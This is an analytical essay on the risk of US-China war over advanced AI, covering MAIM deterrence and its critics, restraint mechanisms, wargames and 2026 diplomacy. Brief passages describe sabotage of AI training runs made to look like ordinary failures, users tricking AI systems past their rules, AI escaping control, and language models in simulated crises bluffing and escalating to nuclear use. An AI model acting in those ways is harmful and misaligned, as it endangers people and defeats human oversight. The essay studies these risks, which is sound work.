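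They also recommend that governments keep any confrontation limited by agreeing on what each step of escalation means, building large data centers far from cities, and developing better cyberattacks so that they need missiles less. Governments should also promise not to fortify data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972 to keep both sides vulnerable. Inspections could show which data centers only run consumer services. Eventually, AI inspectors might examine a facility's code and report only whether it was building a dangerous new model.

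The RAND analyst Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, attacking first was pointless because the other side could still retaliate. MAIM depends on a permanent threat to strike first in response to a rival's research.

### Would a rival see the danger in time?

Mazarr had already criticized MAIM with two RAND colleagues in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They doubted that either country could carry out the threat or know when to do so. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wrote another critique, as did David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja published a reply. Delaney later brought together the arguments on both sides in *Crucial Considerations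 in ASI Deterrence*, using the example of China trying to stop an American project.

Delaney expects China to be able to follow American progress, because it has capable intelligence services and American companies probably can't keep them out. Hendrycks and his coauthors claim that a single undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. If an intelligence explosion took months or years, China would also have time to respond.

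But China could have excellent information about an AI system and still misjudge what it would lead to. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A sudden breakthrough in algorithms could also leave China too little time to react.

MAIM works better when security is weak. Delaney suggests that its supporters should not want American laboratories to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see and disrupt the work there. Yet *Superintelligence Strategy* also says developers should keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and a laboratory that Chinese agents can break into may be open to other thieves too.

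The lack of an agreed threshold is a harder problem. Washington could keep adding computing power in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would watch the other with growing paranoia, creating what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

Defenders of MAIM have two replies, according to Delaney's review. First, an uncertain threshold can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is more careful because one might. Second, China could show where its limits lie by starting with small attacks and leaving time to negotiate before trying anything worse.

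The comparison with Russian aircraft is only partly convincing. If NATO responds too weakly to one flight, it can respond more firmly to the next, but a state that waits too long to stop an intelligence explosion may not get another chance. Small attacks also serve as a warning only if the victim notices them. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends sabotage that would be hard to tell from the ordinary failures of a training run, so a company could blame its own software, fix the problem and start again.

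### Could sabotage do enough damage, and would anyone risk it?

Rehman and colleagues argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A defender of MAIM can answer that an attacker would not need to hit every target, because the largest computers are concentrated in a few places. China might also plant hidden malicious code in an American model, or claim that it had. The US military might then be afraid to use the model.

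Delaney also mentions a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse could destroy electronics across the United States and set AI back by years. This might work as sabotage, but it would be a nuclear attack on the whole country's power supply. The threat would be hard to believe, and carrying it out would probably start the war that MAIM is meant to prevent.

The balance could also change as defenses improve, for example if developers spread a training run over many sites or move it underground. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend only on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

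The effects of even successful sabotage may not last. Delaney counts a Chinese campaign as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months. That might be enough for a rival that had almost caught up, but a rival two years behind would have to keep attacking, and each attack would give the United States another reason to retaliate.

MAIM therefore involves a trade-off between credibility and effect. A government can believably threaten a small cyberattack, but the damage may be minor. A missile strike could do much more damage, but the threat would be harder to believe because China would have to expect fierce retaliation. Delaney adds that Washington might think China was bluffing, because Beijing has issued many "final warnings" without following through.

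Supporters of MAIM can reasonably argue that Washington might still give way. American voters probably care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. If China was frightened enough to attack, it might also agree to limit its own AI program in return for American restraint. The US government could then say it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns.

However, a government might respond to the threat of sabotage by racing harder. Rehman and colleagues pointed out that a state might be able to block a rival's attack if it reached superintelligence before the attack came. The threat would then give states a reason to work faster and in secret.

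Delaney puts rough probabilities on the argument:

- There is about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If so, there is about a 60 percent chance that China will delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage or attack.
- If that happens, there is about a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down.

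Multiplying these gives about 25 percent for the whole sequence. The same numbers give about a 17 percent chance that China carries out a serious campaign and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). This includes cases where Washington might repair the damage and carry on without hitting back, so it is not an estimate of the chance of war. The underlying probabilities are one analyst's judgments, and they depend on one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

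Under Delaney's definition, even the successful outcome follows attacks that set the United States back at least six months. That resembles the mutual sabotage in Root's simplest game. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which succeeds when nobody uses the weapons, MAIM might require repeated sabotage to keep the threat believable.

Some people might accept a higher risk of war to gain time. Delaney says the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would improve the chance of making superintelligence safe, and how one compares a future shared with China to one the United States dominates. Someone who thinks uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone could prefer MAIM even if they agree that it makes war more likely.

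### Making an attack less attractive

MAIM is meant to stop a state from building superintelligence alone. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, instead considers how to stop a state from attacking someone else's AI program. He describes three approaches, which correspond to denial, punishment and inducement in the study of deterrence.

Denial means making an attack likely to fail. A government can hide, reinforce or defend its facilities, or keep spare capacity elsewhere. These measures don't depend on promises or threats, but the government has to pay for them in advance. It must also protect many kinds of targets, because an attacker can look for the weakest one. Low odds of success may not discourage an attack that costs almost nothing, such as some cyberattacks. Mueller also counts striking the rival's weapons first as denial, although that could start the war the government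 wants to avoid.

A government can try to deter sabotage of its AI program by threatening to punish the attacker. Threatening the attacker's own AI program might not be enough, because a state that is losing the race may be willing to sacrifice its weaker program to cripple a stronger one. A threat of greater harm is less credible if the attack is minor. Drawing a clear red line makes retaliation more credible, but the attacker then knows how far it can safely go. The threat may also have little effect if the attacker expects to remain anonymous.

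A government can use inducements to make peace more attractive, such as sharing technology, being open about its plans or leaving some of its own facilities vulnerable. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders thought their prospects would get worse if they waited. Chinese leaders might reason the same way if they expected a decisive defeat in AI. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well, because a single concession gives it no reason to keep the bargain.

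These approaches can interfere with each other. A data center cannot be well protected and also reassure rivals by being easy to attack. Protecting it could also tempt a frightened rival to strike before the work was finished. Mueller favors measures that cause few of these problems, especially spare capacity and better ways to identify attackers. Unlike a new missile, a backup data center doesn't directly threaten anyone, although it adds to a country's computing power.

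He is fairly optimistic that great powers can avoid a major war. Governments often dislike and fear each other without going to war, and the obvious harm a major war would do makes it easier to deter than a small, secret attack. But he worries that a small attack could escalate. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military, though AI companies have an incentive to make such claims to attract investors.

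### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr thinks MAIM is designed for the wrong future, one in which a sudden leap to superintelligence could give one country control over the rest. He expects many small advances that arrive at different times in different fields and take years to turn into products or weapons. If he is right, there will be no single moment when China or the United States must attack or submit. He thinks the more immediate dangers will come from terrorists, criminals and AI systems that escape control, and bombing a rival's data centers would do little about those.

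His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Each would improve its intelligence about the other's progress and about dangerous uses of AI. The United States would keep investing so that it did not fall far behind. Most importantly, the United States would protect its data centers, power supplies and other essential services, and prepare people to cope when some of these services failed.

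Mazarr accepts that the promise would not be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. The other parts are meant to make peace possible without that trust. China would have less reason to attack if it knew that an attack would not cripple American AI and that the United States could still retaliate. Mazarr's case is weakest if AI improves very suddenly. Backup data centers would help the United States survive a Chinese attack, but they would not ease China's fear of an American system that could soon dominate it. To ease that fear, China would need resilience of its own. Beijing might also see continued American investment as a race for dominance, even if Washington described it differently.

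*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare for several possible paths to AGI without trying to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons. It could then survive a period when another country was ahead and still have choices afterward.

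Resilience would reduce America's reasons to start a war. If Washington believed it could withstand China's new weapons, a Chinese breakthrough would no longer force it to choose between attack and surrender. But some countermeasures might alarm China. A system that defended American networks by breaking into Chinese ones, for example, would also be useful in a surprise attack.

### A cartel to mark military AI

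In the same RAND collection as Mueller, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think governments will struggle to limit AI directly. Civilian and military systems look much alike, and an inspector who examined them closely enough to tell the difference would learn valuable secrets. Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because a visit to a power plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

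They suggest making the difference easier to see. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in similar ways. Military planners then put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while space agencies kept launching large rockets from above ground. This left a visible difference between a weapon and a civilian rocket, although nobody had made these choices to help arms control.

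Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Members could require military systems to carry a digital mark, use special chips or run on separate networks, and auditors would check compliance. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to buy advanced military AI from its members.

Companies might join for commercial reasons, since governments are major customers and could choose to buy only from members. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of American chemical companies, which could have lost $600 million a year if they had been shut out of markets regulated by the Chemical Weapons Convention.

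A mark can identify a military system whose owner is following the rules, but a government with a secret project would leave the mark off. Vaynman and Volpe recognize this problem and say a cartel is possible only if cheating would bring a small advantage that the cheater could not keep secret for long, and if the first country to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its adversaries. The cartel might therefore reduce suspicion about drones and missiles in a fairly even competition, but countries could not rely on it in a race that each side expected to be decisive.

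### Could a dominant state bind itself?

The commitment problem remains. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They note the familiar problems that a dominant state could ignore penalties and that new leaders might break old promises, and they also warn that power might change leaders who now mean well.

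Most promises would fail even with a penalty for breaking them, because the penalty would be too small. Suppose, for illustration, that an aggressive American government would gain 100 points by dominating China and lose 30 points in reputation by breaking a public promise not to. It would still come out 70 points ahead. The penalty would have to be at least 100 points to restrain it.

Spending money in advance to prove good intentions would not help. The government would have lost the money whether or not it later attacked, so it would still gain 100 points by attacking. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive government might be more willing to pay than a peaceful one, because avoiding war now would give it time to become dominant.

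Through regular diplomatic talks, China could learn which goals American officials care about, and Washington could learn if its reassurances were failing. Talks would not bind a dominant United States, because officials can easily say things they don't mean and leaders can change their minds.

**Rules for AI systems.** Developers could instruct AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty and refuse to help overthrow their governments. The instruction would be a strong limit if nobody could remove it, get around it or build another system without it. At present, users can often trick AI systems into breaking their rules, and someone with access to a model's internal settings can cheaply retrain it. Even a system that refused to help plan an attack might make a scientific discovery that someone else turned into a weapon.

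Limits built into chips could, in principle, restrain a dominant state by preventing its AI systems from having the most threatening capabilities. But the technology may take several years to develop, and China would have to be sure that there were no secret data centers using ordinary chips.

A president could appoint officials known for restraint and require audits whenever someone removed an AI system's safeguards. These steps might slow a reckless decision, but a later president could replace the officials and change the rules.

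The Pentagon could tell more members of Congress about secret weapons developed with AI and pledge to use them only in response to aggression. That would make it harder to prepare an attack in secret, but it would not physically prevent one. Announcing the new rules might also lead China to expect such weapons.

Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and could close gaps in the rules for reporting covert action. Depending on the wording, a consultation requirement might not cover a quick attack by machines. One past bill defined a significant conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. American voters might also forgive a president who broke a promise to an adversary if they thought the country had gained from it.

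**Assets held abroad.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. That risk would restrain a dominant government only if it needed the chips more than it wanted to win and could not recover them by force. To keep the chips, it would have to secure them at almost the same moment as it struck its rival, which would be harder than attacking the rival alone.

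**Weapons that can only defend.** Engineers might build weapons that could fire only after detecting an attack. This could take away the United States' option of striking first if such weapons made up enough of its arsenal and it had no hidden replacements. However, the United States might trick the detection system into unlocking the weapons, and an enemy might trick it into keeping them locked during a real attack. A weapon that could not work inside certain borders would be easier to design and check.

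**Automatic penalties.** The United States could set up a system that would automatically cut power to its own important military data centers if it struck first. The damage would have to outweigh the gains from attacking, and the government would have to be unable to disable the system or build spare data centers outside it. A false alarm, perhaps created by an enemy, could cripple the country even though it had not attacked.

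Patell and Guest conclude that full reassurance would be very difficult if China were certain that the United States would become dominant and wanted to threaten China's survival. But China may doubt that such dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that it will last. In that case, partial reassurance could be enough.

In the bargaining example used earlier, a lagging state holds half the prize and loses it if its rival gains a decisive advantage and uses it. Suppose the lagging state sees a 50 percent chance that the rival will gain the advantage and an 80 percent chance that the rival would then use it. The lagging state attacks if war would cost it less than 0.2 of the prize. If restraint measures lower the 80 percent to 30 percent, it attacks only if war would cost it less than 0.075. If war would cost it 0.1, those measures would prevent the attack even though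 the lagging state still did not fully trust its rival.

### Which proposals need trust or verification?

In the table, trust means relying on a promise that the other government could break. Verification means checking its facilities, weapons or AI systems.

| Proposal | Trust | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Little, but rivals must believe the threat | Spying could be enough at first, but inspections would make mistakes less likely |
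| Protecting data centers and keeping spare capacity | None | None |
| AGI Rideout | None | None |
| Retaliation | None, but the attacker must believe the threat | No inspections, but the victim must be able to identify the attacker |
| Mazarr's promise not to attack | Yes | Openness would help, but nobody can fully verify intentions |
| Cartel | Some | Yes |
| Diplomacy, appointments and internal rules | Yes | Outsiders could check public rules but not secret exceptions |
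| Chips held abroad | Some, including trust in the host country | Yes, to check how many chips remain at home |
| Rules for AI systems, chip limits, defensive weapons and automatic penalties | Less if the limits cannot be removed | Extensive, including searches for hidden systems |

The United States and China could each start protecting their data centers and improving their ability to identify attackers without waiting for the other to agree. But private companies own most of the American facilities, and Mueller expects them to resist paying for spare capacity and extra security unless they are convinced of the danger.

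## What exercises, simulations and forecasts have found

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival close to AGI, so researchers have looked for indirect evidence. They have asked people to play the roles of governments and AI companies, set language models against each other in simulated crises, and asked experts how likely war is.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

The research organization RAND runs a series of exercises called Infinite Potential. Participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials, with someone acting as the national security adviser. They learn of a sudden crisis involving advanced AI, discuss what it means for the United States and recommend a response. RAND chooses crises that are both emergencies and early signs of where AI is heading.

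RAND's Rich Girven reported 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders played for more than 1,400 hours combined, with about 13 people in each two-hour session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage urged a more aggressive response. This fits Mueller's view that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than its actual effects. But players who already favored confrontation may have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage, in which case the belief did not cause the advice. An aggressive response can also fall well short of war, such as a crash research program or tighter limits on chip exports.

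Other scenarios deal with dangers that could arise without a war between great powers:

- Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on four runs of a crisis that again went before a simulated Principals Committee.
- Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other specialists. The players faced a pandemic that began with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI.
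- Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, took the same method to Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet.

These exercises cannot show how often a crisis would lead to war. The players advise one government and stop after making recommendations, so no opposing team decides whether to retaliate. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. The exercises can still show whether officials would have any useful choices between protesting and attacking, as Kennedy had in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis.

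### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game with opposing sides. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games of it played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Most games had 8 to 12 players, but some at conferences had up to 60.

The players form four teams. Two play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years:

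1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team picks a few policy actions and divides its AI research among projects. It can keep these choices secret.
3. The facilitator works out what happens when everyone's choices take effect at once. Dice and the teams' scores for military, cyber and diplomatic power help to settle contested actions.

Teams do research to unlock more advanced technology until they can build "radically transformative AI." This includes AGI and large collections of specialized AI services that could change society as much as the steam engine or farming did. When a team deploys such a system, another dice roll helps determine whether it is safe. If any team's system is unsafe, the story ends badly for everyone.

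### What the players did

Gruetzemacher and two of his coauthors ran the games. Their paper gives no total for wars and describes how often most events happened in words such as "quite a few."

| Event | How often it happened |
|---|---|
| Theft of AI models or research secrets | One of the most common events |
| An attack by the runner-up to stop the leader | Quite a few games |
| A Chinese invasion to seize Taiwan's chip factories | About a third of the most recent games |
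| Use of nuclear weapons | A few games |
| An agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly | A few games, usually with at least one team breaking it |
| A team delaying its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns | Never |

In the games, the attacks on the leader came closest to preventive war, but many fell short of war. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give an example in which China and Tencent learn that Alphabet is close to transformative AI and launch a joint cyberattack to stop the project or steal it. Players generally seemed to think cyberattacks broke fewer norms than military force.

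Some games ended in military conflict. Usually the losing side feared that its rival's AI would threaten its survival and had no treaty to protect its independence. Chinese teams were also more likely to use force when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. In those games, China had a reason to attack even if it did not expect the United States to use AI against it.

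A lagging state can have less reason to go to war if AI is easy to steal, but in the games theft could also make the final stage less stable. One bloc often led in AI while the other led in cyber power, and a successful theft near the end could suddenly reverse their positions. The two sides then sometimes negotiated and sometimes attacked each other. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider such thefts one of the most likely triggers of a conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race.

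Taiwan became a target mainly because of its chip factories. An invasion set American companies back badly, and China could sometimes use the captured factories to build up its own computing power. But fighting over Taiwan usually did not decide the game. In one example, a Chinese blockade slowed American AI research and provoked a response from Washington, but the two sides kept the conflict from growing.

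The games that went well usually involved early cooperation. Players had the best chance of a good outcome when they built trust over several years, agreed on thorough inspections and paused before anyone reached AGI. Negotiations that began near the end of a game rarely satisfied both governments, and players often broke hurried agreements. The facilitator could test an agreement by asking each team in private whether it would comply. Cheating was harder when the teams had put more work into verification.

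Building up military power was often less destabilizing than building up cyber power, perhaps because rivals could see the military buildup happening. This gives some support to Kreps's argument that rivals are safer when they can observe each other's progress.

After years of running the game, the facilitators were much more worried that an AI race could cause a direct military conflict, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. They now regard a promise to leave the other side's political system alone as critical whenever one country's AI is likely to dominate. Patell and Guest found that same promise very hard to make believable.

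### Why war in a game is not a forecast

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. That conclusion is too strong to draw from a game whose designers assumed a race from the start. The games can show that well-informed people find certain paths to war believable and will follow them under pressure, but how often they do so depends heavily on the rules.

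A team that breaks an agreement on the game's last turn, for example, doesn't have to live with lost trade or angry allies. The threat of later punishment, which supports restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues, disappears when both sides know the game is about to end. Real governments seldom know that a decision is their last important one. But a government might believe this about its decision on how to respond to a rival's superintelligence, and the game's last turn would then represent its position fairly well.

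The scoring also encourages conflict. Teams can win by accumulating military or cyber power, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. They deliberately made AI advance faster in the game than they expected in reality, which left players less time to build trust. Actual progress was later closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts, so this choice may have distorted the results less than they intended.

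Most players were young, educated and fairly wealthy Europeans or North Americans, and many already worked on AI or were training to, so they were not representative of the people who would decide on war. Eight of the games took place entirely online, and the other 35 were in Europe, the United States and Singapore, with none in China. Teams in Chinese roles tended to take safety at least as seriously as those in American roles, but this may show only how Western players imagine the Chinese government. The facilitators doubt that players who felt confident in a role were playing it accurately.

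The same three people designed the game, ran it and interpreted the results. They filled in standard reports for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied partly on memory. They discuss these weaknesses and would like other teams to run comparable games.

Even a careful count would leave a lot of uncertainty. If four of a dozen "most recent games" included an invasion of Taiwan, the 95 percent confidence interval for how often the game produces an invasion under the same rules would run from about 10 to 65 percent. That range would describe the game and its usual players. Applying it to the world would also require knowing how likely a close race is. If a close race had a 30 percent chance and led to an invasion a third of the time, the chance of an invasion by that route would be 10 percent, but only if real leaders behaved as the players did.

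Real leaders might well behave differently from players in an exercise. Players could be more reckless because nobody dies when they start a war. But real leaders may have to make decisions while exhausted, frightened or under pressure from their generals, which could make them more dangerous.

### When language models play the leaders

Researchers can run many more games if they replace the human players with AI. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash act as the leaders of nuclear-armed superpowers. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns.

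On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move, and then both moved at the same time. Each announced an intention and separately chose an action, so it could bluff. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

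The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever gave in or withdrew. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did occur, and Payne found that the moral taboo against nuclear weapons did not restrain the models.

Deadlines, which appeared in 12 of the 21 games, made a large difference. GPT-5.2 lost all its games against the other models when there was no time limit, often because it seemed passive. With a deadline, it won three quarters of them and was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. As with the last turn of Intelligence Rising, how much players escalate can depend on how much time the designer gives them.

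*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier work of this kind. In one experiment, five models handled a simulated 14-day crisis by choosing among 27 actions, and all were prone to sudden escalation. In another, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper also reports that two simple, nontechnical changes to how people used the models greatly reduced escalation in an existing wargame.

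These experiments are useful to a military considering asking a language model for advice, but they provide little evidence about whether human governments will fight over AI. Payne's crises involved alliances, resources, fear of a first strike and the survival of regimes, with countries loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Payne also cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. If models are generally more aggressive than people, the number of wars they fight in simulations would overstate the risk of human leaders going to war.

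### Forecasts of great-power war

Forecasters estimate the probability of real events, but their questions are often only loosely related to war over AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, held a tournament on threats to humanity for 169 people, some of them experts and others "superforecasters" with unusually good records on earlier questions. In 2024 the institute published *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a survey on nuclear war. *Welcome to 2035*, a survey published in 2025 by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked strategists whether they expected another world war.

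| Event | Respondents | By | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 percent of humanity within five years | Nuclear experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2100 | Median of 8 percent from the experts and 4 percent from the superforecasters |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | 110 experts and 41 skilled forecasters | 2045 | Median of 5 percent from the experts and 1 percent from the superforecasters |
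| Another world war, fought on several fronts among great powers | 357 strategists and other specialists | 2035 | About 40 percent of respondents expected it |

The Atlantic Council's figure, which looks far more alarming than the others, is the share of respondents who expected a world war, not the probability they gave it. That share should be zero if every respondent thought the chance was 45 percent, and 100 percent if they all thought it was 55 percent. The figure also covers a broader event than the others do, because a world war need not involve nuclear weapons.

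The two nuclear questions leave out most of the conflicts that an AI race might cause. If the United States and China fought a conventional war over Taiwan and 100,000 people died, the answer to both questions would still be no. A nuclear war between other countries, such as India and Pakistan, would make both answers yes if it killed enough people.

None of these questions is specifically about a war between the United States and China, and none covers whether AI would be the cause. The forecasters may have given AI some weight when they answered, but probably not much if they expected it to develop slowly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on all the AI benchmark questions that came due in 2024 and 2025. Their estimates of the risk of nuclear war might have been higher if they had foreseen how quickly AI would improve.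 Or they might have stayed much the same, since someone can expect rapid progress and still agree with Fearon that nuclear deterrence would survive it.

A forecaster may think AI could greatly increase the risk of war and still give a low overall probability of it. Suppose she puts the chance of a close race to AGI in the next ten years at 20 percent, and the chance of war between the United States and China at 10 percent with such a race and 2 percent without one. Her overall forecast is then 3.6 percent (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2), although she believes a close race would make war five times as likely. To measure that effect, researchers would have to ask her for the probability of war in each case.

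## How the United States and China have behaved so far

A government that accepted all five premises of the argument for war would see its rival's AI program as a threat to its own survival. It would try to deny the rival chips and computing power, prepare to stop the program by force, and attack once a decisive lead seemed close. The United States restricts China's access to chips, but there is no public evidence that either country has attacked the other's AI laboratories or data centers. Their presidents met three times between May and November 2026, and their governments agreed to talk about the risks of AI.

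### American statements about winning

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. The commission advises Congress and had no power to start such a program itself. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up science with AI, and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but private companies still build the most advanced American models.

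In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower AI development. Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that rushing safety rules into law would make the United States lose the race to China.

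Both men made these remarks while arguing against regulation at home. Although the remarks sound like the first premise, that a lead in AI would be decisive, neither man explained what winning would let the United States do to China. Trump also insists that the United States is ahead, and a government that expects to stay ahead has little reason to attack.

The administration calls all AI "super intelligence", including today's chatbots, so its use of the term doesn't mean that the government expects machines far more capable than people.

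### What China can buy and rent

Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies can buy under an American license. In an interview reported by TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind.

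Chinese companies could also rent better chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued a rule against this (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, China.

Suppliers now need a US license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to TechCrunch figures in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is low by the standards of leading developers, since Meta used about 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. The restriction also covers companies from Russia,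 Iran, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes.

Under the rule, chips already installed in a data center can require a new authorization if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a license. *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), from the law firm Jones Day, adds that suppliers need a license if someone will use the computing power to train models for Chinese customers.

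The rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It also repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced.

American policy shows distrust of China, but it is hard to reconcile with a belief that a lead of a few months would decide the outcome. A government that expected a Chinese breakthrough to end American independence would be very unlikely to license sales of H200 chips to China. Officials may hope the sales will keep China dependent on American technology, a sensible aim in a long commercial contest.

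Export controls can make war less likely by giving Washington a way to slow China without using force, but they can also make war more likely if Beijing concludes that the United States is trying to secure a permanent lead. The American oil embargo of 1941 had a similar effect on Japan. China's response so far has been economic. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and Beijing could again ban exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in electronics and weapons.

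### What the two governments agreed

The Chinese and American accounts of the talks differ, sometimes on important points.

| Meeting in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Trump said he and Xi had discussed "guardrails," but the White House did not confirm any new talks | The leaders agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue," with another exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," with another exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents |
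| Shenzhen, November | People must take part in military decisions that use AI, and AI must not run major operations alone | The two countries should cooperate on safety risks and keep AI under human control |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both September texts, which agree on almost everything except the name of the technology. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the September summit produced no formal AI agreement. *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (ChinaFile, 2026) notes that the summit also left Taiwan and technology competition unresolved.

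The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN), and the two sides later set the next round for November 27. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he wanted the talks to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." The details of the incident channel were still unsettled on the day of the Shenzhen summit, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* in the Brazilian magazine Veja.

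The military understanding is the most ambitious result and the least certain. Bessent announced it on television, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. The Czech outlet Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. It is also unclear whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, so the promise does little to solve the commitment problem.

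An incident channel requires less trust, because both governments want to avoid an unintended war. But it works only if both sides answer, and in February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. Kelly and colleagues therefore want the two governments to develop a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Officials from the US Treasury and China's economic ministries might also be the wrong people to explain a malfunctioning weapon.

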